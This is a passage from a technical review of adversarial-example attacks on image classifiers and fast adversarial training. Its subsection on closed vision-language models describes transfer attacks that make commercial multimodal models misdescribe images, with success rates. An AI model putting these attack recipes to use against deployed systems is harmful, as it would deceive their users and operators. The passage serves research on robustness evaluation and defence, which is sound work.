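Kurakin and colleagues concluded that single-step attacks were the best choice for black-box attacks. That was true of the methods they compared, but within about a year a small change to the multi-step attack had reversed the result. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, argued that FGSM underfits the source model because it relies on a linear approximation over a long step, while the basic iterative method overfits by following every turn of the gradient. Their attack, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients:

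total = μ · (previous total) + gradient / (L1 norm of the gradient)

next image = current image + α · sign(total)

The decay factor μ sets how much of the running total of past gradients to keep at each step, and the step size α is ε divided by the number of steps. Suppose one pixel's normalised gradient entries over four steps are 3, −1, 2 and −1. The basic iterative method moves the pixel up, down, up and down, so it ends where it started. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2, 4 and 3, so MI-FGSM raises the pixel all four times.

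Dong and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images with a perturbation size of 16 grey levels, using ten steps for the multi-step attacks. Perturbations computed on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 on 28.2% of images with FGSM, 22.8% with the basic iterative method and 48.8% with MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM also fooled Inception v3 itself on every image. Without momentum, each added step made transfer worse. Dong and colleagues attribute the improvement from momentum mainly to steadier step directions, which keep the attack out of small regions of error specific to one network. They also mention that steadier steps may produce a perturbation with a greater Euclidean length, which would be a simpler explanation.

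Another way to avoid overfitting is to attack several source models at once. Dong and colleagues averaged the raw class scores of three networks and computed the gradient of the resulting loss. The perturbations fooled a fourth network, Inception v3, on 45.7% of images with FGSM, 72.1% with the basic iterative method and 87.9% with MI-FGSM. With three source models, the basic iterative method transferred much better than FGSM even without momentum.

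Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, varied the image instead. Before half of the gradient computations, on average, they randomly enlarged the image and padded it with zeros, which earlier researchers had done as a defence. This favours perturbations that don't depend on one exact alignment of pixels. With perturbations of 15 grey levels made on Inception v3, Inception v4 misclassified 14.8% of images from the basic iterative method, 35.5% with varied inputs, 36.6% with momentum and 63.9% with both. Networks trained on perturbations from other models still resisted well, misclassifying at most 14.3% of the images from the combined attack on Inception v3.

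Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested the many successors of these methods under the same conditions in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They computed perturbations of 16 grey levels on ResNet-50 and tried them on seven other ordinary networks and five defences. The last column below averages over these twelve targets and excludes ResNet-50.

| Attack | Inception v3 | Vision transformer | Average of 12 targets |
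|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 32.8% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| Basic iterative method | 17.7% | 7.5% | 21.7% |
| Momentum (MI-FGSM) | 37.4% | 14.5% | 33.1% |
| Momentum with resizing and padding | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.6% |
| MEF | 91.4% | 68.4% | 75.7% |
| OPS | 98.7% | 90.6% | 90.4% |

MEF searches for a perturbation whose neighbours also have a high loss, so that a slightly different model is likely to misclassify the image too. OPS averages gradients over many transformed inputs and random perturbations. FGSM still transfers better than the basic iterative method, as it did in 2016, but the best multi-step attacks now succeed about three times as often. But some of the published progress is illusory. Wang and colleagues found that several newer attacks did worse than an older one that should have been their baseline.

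The choice of source model can matter as much as the attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that networks trained to resist attacks are better sources, because they rely on object-level features that many models use. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) agrees that resistant networks are sensitive to the same changes, and found that plain PGD transfers between them about as well as OPS does. But it found weak transfer from resistant networks to ordinary ones, so the two papers disagree about how general the advantage is. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) found that varying the inputs by random resizing can reduce transfer from resistant networks.

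### Closed vision-language models

The makers of commercial vision-language models don't publish the weights, so an attacker has to rely on transfer or on many queries. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tried to make such models describe one picture as if it were another. They altered the first picture in 300 steps of 1 grey level, within a limit of 16, until five open image encoders represented it much like the second. They also varied the picture's brightness and colour balance at each step.

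To score the attack, they asked the target model to describe both the altered picture and the second picture in at most 25 words. An attack counted as a success if another model, GPT-4o, rated the similarity of the two descriptions at 0.5 or more. Across 1,000 pairs of pictures, the average success rate was 86.3% on six open models and 75.0% on six commercial ones. In August 2026, Jia and colleagues repeated the test on five newer commercial models.

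| Target model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% |

The average for these five was 66.7%, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier attack that Jia and colleagues tried on them. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also found commercial models harder to reach than open ones, and suggests this is because they differ more from the source models. None of these results comes from a single-step attack, so they show how much transfer has improved since FGSM, but not how well FGSM would work against such systems.

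### Printing and photographing the pictures

In their other 2016 paper, Kurakin and colleagues tested whether a perturbation survives a camera. They printed clean and altered ImageNet pictures side by side on an office printer, then photographed the sheets under ordinary indoor lighting with a phone held roughly straight above the page. They deliberately didn't control the distance, angle or light. A program used QR codes in the corners of each sheet to correct the perspective and crop the pictures. The same Inception v3 network that had supplied the gradients then classified them, so the experiment isolates the effect of printing and photography from the effect of changing the model.

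They defined the destruction rate as the share of successful attacks that the photograph undoes:

destruction rate = (altered images that the photograph returns to the right label) / (images that the attack changed from right to wrong)

They measured it on 102 randomly chosen images for each attack and size, and on 102 images selected because the attack had made the network at least 80% confident in a wrong label before printing. The results at 16 grey levels were as follows.

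| Attack | Accuracy on image files | Accuracy on photographs | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative method | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Photography reversed the ranking of the attacks. The least-likely-class method succeeded almost every time on image files, but photography undid 72.2% of its successes, compared with 12.5% for FGSM. Accuracy under FGSM hardly changed, because photography also made the network misclassify a few images it had classified correctly before. Accuracy on photographs of the matching clean images was 79.8%. The 12.5% is imprecise because it is based on only about 50 successful attacks, but the gap between the methods is far too large to be due to chance.

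Choosing images on which the attack had worked with high confidence helped FGSM and hurt the multi-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues explain that multi-step attacks often reach high confidence through precise combinations of pixel values, which the camera doesn't preserve. Larger perturbations survived the camera more often. For FGSM on random images, the destruction rate was 61.1% at 2 grey levels, 46.7% at 4 and 33.3% at 8.

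They also showed that printed pictures, including one of a washing machine, could fool a phone app that recognizes images through the camera, even though they had not used the app's network to compute the perturbation. The demonstration used only a few pictures, so it gives no success rate.

### Compression, blur and resizing

Kurakin and colleagues applied simpler changes to 1,000 adversarial image files, with a perturbation size of 16 grey levels, to find out which part of the process undoes the attacks. Changing the brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the successes of FGSM and the basic iterative method, and less than 20% of those of the least-likely-class method. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80% to 90% of the multi-step attacks' successes. FGSM was again the hardest to undo, and no change removed every adversarial example.

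Blur and resizing remove fine patterns because they average neighbouring pixels. If a perturbation alternates between +16 and −16 from one pixel to the next, averaging each pixel with its two neighbours along the row reduces the changes to about 5 grey levels, and halving the picture's width by averaging pairs removes them. If the pattern has stripes four pixels wide instead, averaging each pair within a stripe leaves the full 16. JPEG has a similar effect because it splits the picture into small blocks, represents each as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones less precisely.

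FGSM noise isn't especially coarse in this sense, since its signs can change from pixel to pixel, but it has other advantages, including strength. FGSM moves nearly every value by the full 16 grey levels, and Inception v3 is about as inaccurate at 8 grey levels as at 16, so a camera that halves the noise barely reduces the attack's effect. Lost strength alone can't explain why the least-likely-class attack failed. Even with a limit of 2 grey levels, it reduces accuracy on image files to about 23%, compared with 60.0% on photographs of the 16-level version. The camera must also have disrupted the pattern the attack relied on.

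An attacker can make the perturbation coarser by blurring the gradient before taking its sign. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, adding this blur to MI-FGSM raised its success rate from 13.3% to 32.3% against DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then uses an image generator to clean it. Against MobileNet-v2, an ordinary network, the blur lowered the success rate from 53.4% to 46.9%. Plain FGSM also did slightly better against DiffPure than MI-FGSM without the blur, with a success rate of 15.8%, but its success rates on the seven ordinary target networks were 2.6 to 8.7 percentage points lower.

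Coarse patterns may also transfer better between models. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) cites an earlier analysis that found that the part of the gradient specific to the source model lies mostly in the gradient's finest patterns. If so, blurring the gradient removes much of what would not have affected a different model.

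Recent transfer attacks survive ordinary image processing well. Jia and colleagues processed their altered pictures in several ways before testing them on six commercial vision-language models, with 100 pairs of pictures per model.

| Processing | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| JPEG at quality 75 | 80.3% |
| Rounding each colour to 16 levels | 77.8% |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 pixels | 60.5% |

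Rounding lowered the attack's success rate by less than 8 percentage points, even though the rounded levels are 17 grey levels apart, which is more than the size limit. A value that moves by 16 will usually cross a rounding threshold, so a change smaller than the rounding step can survive. The median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle one of the nine values around it, removed more of the fine pattern, but the attack still succeeded in most cases.

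## Why can a model resist the single step and still be easy to fool?

FGSM takes its direction from the gradient at the unmodified image, so a network can withstand it either by correctly classifying every image within the perturbation limit or by having a misleading gradient at that one point. Either property lowers the loss equally well when a network is trained on FGSM images, and this training has often produced a misleading gradient instead of a robust network.

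### Training on attacked digits

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this kind of training in the same paper as the attack. For a maxout network on MNIST, they gave equal weight to each image and its FGSM version:

training loss = ½ · J(x, y) + ½ · J(x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)), y)

The training program recomputes the perturbations from the current weights, so the network always trains on attacks against its latest version. Training with perturbations limited to 0.25 cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise had barely changed it. Accuracy on clean digits also improved slightly. A larger network had an error rate of 1.14% after ordinary training and averaged 0.78% after training on FGSM images.

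Perturbations computed on the original network fooled the trained network on 19.6% of digits, compared with 17.9% for perturbations computed on the trained network itself. This hinted at a problem, because having the weights should help an attacker, yet the trained network's own gradient was slightly less effective at fooling it than the original network's gradient.

### One step and many steps on ImageNet

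Kurakin and colleagues applied the method to Inception v3. In each batch of 32 training images, they replaced 16 with altered versions, made by taking one step towards the least likely class. They chose the size of each perturbation at random, up to 16 grey levels, because networks trained at one fixed size became robust only to that size. The table gives accuracy at 16 grey levels.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Training on single steps |
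|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Basic iterative method | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |

(The multi-step results come from separate measurements, in which clean accuracy was 78.3% and 77.4%.)

The adversarially trained network was almost as accurate against a single-step attack as on clean images. It was only slightly more accurate than the ordinary network against an attack that took many steps towards the least likely class, and slightly less accurate against the basic iterative method. All these attacks could change each pixel by up to 16 grey levels, so training had not made the network robust to changes of that size in general.

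However, training on one single-step attack also helped against another. In a shorter training run, a network trained on steps towards the least likely class classified 72.2% of images correctly under FGSM, compared with 36.7% for an ordinary network. Training on random signs gave 32.7%, so noise was no more useful on ImageNet than on MNIST.

### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, the network classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images, 86.2% on images attacked at 2 grey levels, and 88.7% at 8. The network got about 23 of every 100 clean images wrong, and the attack at 8 grey levels must have turned at least 12 of those errors into correct answers.

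Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about the label. For the classifier of threes and sevens, for example, the sign pattern alone shows whether the digit is a three or a seven. A network trained on such images could learn to recognise the pattern and ignore the digit. Perturbations for ImageNet pictures vary more, but Kurakin and colleagues believe a single step is still simple and predictable enough for a network to recognise.

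The effect disappeared with an attack that does not need the true label. When training and testing both used steps towards the least likely class, accuracy at a perturbation of 8 grey levels was 73.4%, below the clean accuracy of 77.3%. The effect also disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied.

Label leaking can go unnoticed if the attack causes more errors than it corrects, because accuracy under attack then stays below clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the maxout network from 2014 and found that it leaked 79 labels among 10,000 test digits at a limit of 0.3. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than that.

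Their remedy for testing is to compute the step from the label the network predicts. This works less well for training. A network trained on such steps classified only 40.0% of images correctly under ordinary FGSM at 16 grey levels, barely more than a network without that training. They therefore recommend training on steps towards the least likely class or a random one.

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, found that the effect can occur without leaking the label during training. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with steps towards the least likely class, so the training perturbations did not use the true label. The network's accuracy was 92.3% on clean images. Under FGSM it was 86.0% at 2 grey levels and 95.2% at 16, but a multi-step attack reduced it to 9.2% at only 4.

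They attribute this to the gradient reversing along the path of the step. On a smaller network trained in the same way, they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient at the FGSM image. The correlation fell faster along the FGSM step than along a random direction, and was slightly negative between about 1 and 3 grey levels. Where the correlation is negative, moving further along the original direction tends to lower the loss, which makes the image easier to classify.

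The two explanations are compatible, but if the gradient is reversed, computing the step from the predicted label hides the misleading gradient without fixing it. When a step computed from the true label overshoots and lowers the loss, it can correct a mistake, which pushes accuracy above the clean level. When a step computed from the predicted label overshoots in the same way, it reinforces the answer the network already gave, so accuracy stays close to the clean level. The ImageNet network that scored 73.9% against one step and 1.5% against many showed no sign of label leaking in that single-step test.

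### Two solutions to one training problem

A model has masked gradients if its input gradient is of little use for finding damaging perturbations, even though such perturbations exist nearby. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed why single-step training can lead to this state. The aim of the training is to make the worst loss within the size limit small:

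worst loss = the largest J(x + δ, y) for any δ within the limit

The program can't compute the worst loss exactly, so it minimises the loss at the image that the single step produces. Two very different kinds of network make that loss small:

robust network: loss after the single step ≈ worst loss ≈ 0

masked network: loss after the single step is far below the worst loss

The masked solution is possible because the network's weights determine both its predictions and the direction of the attack. If the weights change so that the step produces a harmless perturbation, the training loss falls just as it would if the network had become robust.

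Training does not directly optimize for masking. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so a weight update cannot account for how the next perturbation will change in response. Masking presumably builds up because weights that happen to produce weak perturbations have a low training loss, so later updates change them little.

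Tramèr and colleagues found masked gradients in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. They plotted its loss around individual images and found that it curved sharply very close to the original. The gradient there followed a small local feature and was a poor guide to the loss a few grey levels away. The network's gradient was longer on average than an ordinary network's (0.17 compared with 0.10), so the loss was not simply flat near the image, whereas the ballot classifiers had zero gradients.

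They also measured how much of the attainable loss a single step reaches. For 1,000 images, they divided the loss after one step towards the least likely class by the loss after a multi-step attack. The average was 19% for ordinary Inception v3 and 7% for the trained version. These must be the shares reached, although the paper says that the step gets "within 19% of the optimum loss", which would literally mean at least 81%. The paper calls the figure an approximation ratio and treats the drop to 7% as evidence of a weaker attack, whereas on the literal reading the drop would mean a stronger one. The true shares may be lower still, because the multi-step attack may not find the highest loss.

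A share of 19% was enough to fool the ordinary network on 69.6% of images, because the label usually changes long before the loss reaches its maximum. On MNIST, training on FGSM reduced the share from 17% to 0% for one small network, from 25% to 0% for another, and from 49% to 16% for a third, which stayed nearly linear. The more linear a network remains, the better a single gradient identifies damaging perturbations.

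Two transfer experiments also support the conclusion that the training made the network's own perturbations weaker. Tramèr and colleagues computed perturbations on the trained Inception v3 and on an ordinary Inception v3, then tried both sets on an ordinary Inception v4. The error rate was 31.1% with perturbations from the trained network and 39.2% with those from the ordinary one. If training had only made the network immune to strong perturbations, its own perturbations should still have worked well on other networks.

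Perturbations computed on Inception v4 gave the trained network an error rate of 36.3%, compared with 26.6% for a single step computed on the network itself and 22.0% on clean images. An attacker without the trained network's weights could therefore cause about three times as many additional errors as one who used them to take a single step.

### A random move before the step

If the gradient is misleading only very close to the image, an attacker can move away before computing it. Tramèr and colleagues proposed a single-step attack that does this:

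x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

altered image = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ J(x′, y))

The random move changes every pixel value by α, and the gradient step uses the rest of the limit. The attack still needs only one gradient. Tramèr and colleagues used a limit of 16 grey levels and a random move of 8, which left 8 for the gradient step, so each value ends up 16 above the original, 16 below it or unchanged.

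In the experiment, the random move helped against every network, although it would weaken the attack on a locally linear model. On such a model, the random move gains nothing on average and the gradient step is only half as long, so the predicted gain is half that of plain FGSM. About half of the pixel values would also return to their original level. The table gives error rates for steps towards the least likely class.

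| Network | One step | Random move, then one step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, trained on single steps | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained on single steps | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The random move more than doubled the error rate of the trained Inception v3. On that network it worked better than a first step along the gradient, so the gradient at the original image was a worse guide than a random direction. The random move also helped the attack on ordinary networks, though by less, which suggests that they too are less smooth close to an image than further away.

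For example, suppose that changing one pixel value affects a wrong class's lead over the right one as follows.

| Change to the pixel value, in grey levels | −16 | −8 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the wrong class's lead | −14 | −6 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 6 | 14 |

Raising the pixel value increases the wrong class's lead over most of the range, but reduces it within 1 grey level of the original. The gradient at the original image is therefore negative, so FGSM lowers the value by 16. This reduces the wrong class's lead by 14 and makes the picture easier to classify.

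Now suppose the attacker first moves the value up or down by 8 at random. The gradient is positive at both points, so the attacker then raises the value by 8. If the random move was up, the value ends at +16 and the wrong class gains 14. If it was down, the value returns to the original and the wrong class gains nothing. The average gain is 7, which is half the best possible gain but far better than a loss of 14. In an image with thousands of such values, the gain per value would be close to this average.

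The attack also shows whether a change in training has reduced the masking. Tramèr and colleagues trained a small MNIST network on FGSM images, and adding the random move to the attack raised its error rate from 4.3% to 40.6%. When they trained the same design while randomly removing some input pixels, the error rate was 11.6% without the random move and 11.1% with it. They think the missing pixels made the training perturbations more varied.

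Resisting the random-start attack doesn't prove that a network is robust either. Tramèr and colleagues trained another MNIST network on random-start examples until it classified more than 90% of them correctly. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 18.0%.

### What an FGSM result can prove

An attack that works produces an altered image that anyone can check. An attack that fails rules out only one of the many perturbations within the limit. For a given set of images and a given limit,

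accuracy under the worst perturbations ≤ accuracy under FGSM

If FGSM reduces a model's accuracy to 20%, its accuracy under the worst perturbations is at most 20%, regardless of how the model works internally. High accuracy under FGSM is much less informative, because it too is only an upper limit. The ImageNet network had 73.9% accuracy against a single step but no more than 1.5% under the worst perturbations. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe the same asymmetry in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, where a defender has to show that no attack works because an attacker needs only one that does.

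A multi-step attack should fool the model at least as often as FGSM at the same perturbation limit, because it is allowed every perturbation that FGSM can produce. If it fools the model less often, it has missed perturbations that FGSM found, and its result overstates the model's robustness. The attack may have too few steps, a badly chosen step size or a programming error, or it may be following masked gradients.

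Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign of masked gradients, along with four others:

- An attack without access to the weights beats one that has it.
- Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger size limit does not make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no size limit still fails on some images.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. Some of these defences rounded the pixel values, which gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere. To attack them, Athalye and colleagues kept the rounding when they computed the network's output but ignored it when they computed the gradient. With this and similar methods, they completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the other.

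The ballot classifiers show the last sign on the list. *Busting the Paper Ballot* tested several attacks that could change pixel values by up to 255 grey levels, so accuracy should have fallen to zero. Among the attacks that used cross-entropy loss on ResNet-20, only FGSM reduced accuracy to zero, and only for one version of the network. One multi-step attack left another version with 16% accuracy.

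A more recent case is Sabre, a defence that processes an input before classifying it, which a top computer security conference accepted in 2024. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, noticed that Sabre's published accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM, although the PGD attack should be stronger. On recordings of spoken words, reported accuracy also rose with the expected strength of the attack, from 83.57% without an attack to 91.21% under FGSM and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD.

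The cause was a line in the test code that replaced a useful gradient with a poor estimate. When Carlini corrected it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at a perturbation size of 8 grey levels. Sabre's developers changed the defence three times in response, and Carlini broke each new version. Against the last version, following the gradient raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini stepped in the opposite direction and reduced it to 4%.

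The warning signs don't catch every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that add random noise inside the network and argue that researchers should not treat the five signs as a conclusive test. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built a deliberately misleading example for CIFAR-10 by putting a small, very briefly trained image-cleaning network in front of each classifier and picking one of three such combinations at random for each prediction. The system scored 90.8% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong multi-step attacks, but 18.2% under an attack designed for this system. Masked gradients can therefore defeat strong multi-step attacks as well as FGSM.

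### Advice and practice

In their guide to testing, Carlini and colleagues write, "Do not use Fast Gradient Sign (exclusively)". They note that its inventors meant it to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks, not as a strong test. They also warn against testing a model only with the attack used to train it. They recommend multi-step attacks adapted to the defence, attacks transferred from a similar model, and at least one attack that uses no gradients. Researchers should compare the results image by image, because a gradient-free attack that often succeeds where gradient attacks fail is strong evidence of gradient masking.

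Later work supports this advice. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), when researchers retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, measured accuracy fell for all but one, often by more than 10 percentage points. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) stresses that results depend heavily on the attack's settings. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) points to further problems, such as unverified attack code and unequal amounts of computation, and offers a benchmark that ranks attack programs under the same conditions.

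Some recent papers still rely mainly or entirely on FGSM. *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (2026) compares loss functions for training on data with unreliable labels, and tests robustness on images with FGSM at up to 8 grey levels. On PathMNIST, a collection of microscope images of tissue, accuracy collapsed for every loss function. This proves the paper's conclusion that none of them gives real resistance on that collection. The paper also reports that models kept most of their accuracy on the other collections, and names the most robust loss function for each one. A model may score well only because its gradient is less informative, so FGSM alone can't support that ranking.

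*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses FGSM as its main gradient-based test but adds an attack that needs only the model's predicted labels. It runs that attack from 50 test points, so the check is small, but masked gradients can't block it.

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, present masking as an advantage. They tested about 2,200 configurations of networks that detect intrusions in computer traffic, using FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD. Shallow networks with ReLUs resisted these attacks best, even compared with deeper networks trained on adversarial examples. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the benefit of ReLUs to gradient masking, because a ReLU passes back a gradient of zero for any negative input.

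If that explanation is right, the resistance may not extend to attacks that don't use the network's gradient. elShehaby and Matrawy consider those attacks the most practical against such systems, since an outsider rarely has the weights. The shallow networks might still be more robust for other reasons, such as having fewer inputs for an attacker to change. Transferring perturbations from an otherwise identical network with a smooth activation function would help distinguish these explanations. If they fooled the ReLU network much more often than perturbations computed from its own gradient, masking would explain at least part of the result.

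## Can training on single-step attacks make a model robust?

Single-step training can make a network robust to multi-step attacks if it avoids gradient masking. Since 2020, researchers have found several ways to do this. With perturbations of up to 8 grey levels, the best of these methods now match multi-step training on standard datasets of small images. They are less reliable with larger perturbations and on less familiar kinds of images.

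### The training problem and its cost

Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after the worst permitted change to each image:

minimise over θ: the average of [ the largest J(θ, x + δ, y) for any δ within the limit ]

The attacker maximises the loss inside the brackets, and the trainer minimises that maximum. For each batch of images, the program approximates the maximum with an attack and then updates the weights.

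Ordinary training needs one backward pass per batch, for the weight gradient. FGSM training needs a second one for the input gradient. Training with 10-step PGD needs eleven, or 5.5 times as many as FGSM. The ratio of running times can be smaller. When Pan and Yao trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the training images), training took 33 minutes with FGSM and 116 with PGD.

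### Starting from a random point

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, revived FGSM training by changing where the step begins:

start = a random amount between −ε and +ε for every pixel value

perturbation = clip(start + α · sign(input gradient at x + start))

The clip function limits each pixel's change to between −ε and +ε. The attack can start anywhere in that range and take a step longer than ε, unlike the earlier random-start attack by Tramèr and colleagues.

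Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8 grey levels. They shortened training by raising and then lowering the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) over a few dozen epochs or fewer, and by storing numbers at half the usual precision. They tested the networks with PGD, using 50 steps and 10 random starts.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
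|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8, from the image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| One step of 8, from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10, from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16, from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD with 7 steps, same shortened training | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

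They concluded that the random start made FGSM training as effective as PGD training. They based this on a comparison with the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD training, which took almost 83 hours on the same hardware. But that figure came from a different network and a weaker test. With the same network and the same shortened training, PGD was 4.6 points better and took less than six times as long. So the random start recovered most, but not all, of the robustness of PGD training.

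The gap was smaller on MNIST. At a limit of 0.3, accuracy under PGD attack was 88.77% after random-start FGSM training and 89.90% after PGD training. On small networks with a limit of 0.1, Wong and colleagues used an exact solver that proves whether any permitted perturbation changes the label. It verified 96.8% of the digits for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. Masked gradients can't explain that result, because the solver doesn't follow gradients.

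The method also worked on ImageNet photographs. With perturbations of up to 2 grey levels, a ResNet-50 reached 43.43% accuracy under PGD after 12 hours of training. "Free" adversarial training, an earlier shortcut that takes the weight gradient and the input gradient from the same backward pass, reached 43.28% in 52 hours.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in the table are examples of catastrophic overfitting, a term introduced by Wong and colleagues. Partway through training, accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly falls to about zero, while accuracy under the single-step attack used for training stays high or rises. The failure can't be detected from clean accuracy because the network has overfitted to one attack rather than to the training images.

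Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked a ResNet-18 during single-step training on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8 grey levels. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so a single step had been almost as damaging as many. Gradient alignment, their cosine measure of how locally linear the loss is, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

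A collapsed network can resist attacks at one step size and fail at a slightly smaller one. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a CIFAR-10 network trained with plain FGSM and tested it at several step sizes.

| Test limit, in grey levels | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38.17% | 0.19% |
| 5 | 91.33% | 0.04% |
| 9 | 58.07% | 0.04% |
| 13 | 49.33% | 0.07% |
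| 17 | 41.18% | 0.04% |

This pattern has been called epsilon overfitting. Training always places the altered image at the same distance from the original, so the network only has to get the label right at that distance. Images between the original and the altered one can still be misclassified, and a shorter step or a multi-step attack will find them.

The collapse in robustness happens too quickly for most training logs to capture. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 25 batches and found that the collapse took about 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch. Clean accuracy rose during that time, and so did accuracy under three-step PGD, which reached 86% even though ten-step PGD defeated the network. Detecting a collapse therefore requires an attack with more than a few steps.

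Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced a collapse even in a shallow network, which had one convolutional layer with four filters, the small patterns of weights that such a layer slides across the image. One filter had become an edge detector, which greatly amplifies fine noise. When they set it to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

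### Does the random start help by shortening the perturbation?

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the training perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM moves each pixel value to one end of its range, whereas a random start also produces changes in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by altering PGD training so that every perturbation ended with each pixel value at one end of its range. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so the in-between changes were not necessary.

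They proposed that the random start mainly makes the perturbation shorter. If the start has already moved a pixel value in the direction of the step, clipping cuts off part of the step. If the start went the other way, the step has to make up lost ground. For a step of size α, up to 2ε, the typical change to a pixel value (the root mean square) is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With a limit of 8 grey levels and a step of 10, the formula gives a typical change of 7.1 grey levels. A shorter perturbation stays closer to the region where the linear approximation is accurate, so a single step remains a reasonable attack. The formula also fits the failure at a step of 16, which is 2ε. A step that large moves every pixel value to the edge of its allowed range wherever it starts, so the typical change is the full 8 grey levels, and training collapses as it does without a random start.

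If the random start helps by shortening the perturbation, a plain FGSM step of 7 grey levels should work as well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks each way with early stopping and tested them all against PGD at 8 grey levels. Accuracy was 45.35% with the plain step of 7, 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% with a plain step of 8. Shortening the plain step by one grey level therefore gave nearly all the benefit of the random start.

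The random start also only raises the perturbation limit at which FGSM training fails. Without early stopping, plain FGSM training worked up to a limit of 6 grey levels and the random-start version up to 9, but at 10 the random-start version had 0% robust accuracy. Early stopping preserves some robustness at larger limits, but less than PGD training achieves. At 16 grey levels, robust accuracy was 22.24% for the random start with early stopping and 30.65% for 10-step PGD.

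### Keeping the gradients aligned

If a single step fails because the gradient changes too much within the limit, training can penalise the change itself. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, adds a term to the loss:

penalty = λ · (1 − cosine between the gradient at x and the gradient at x + random noise)

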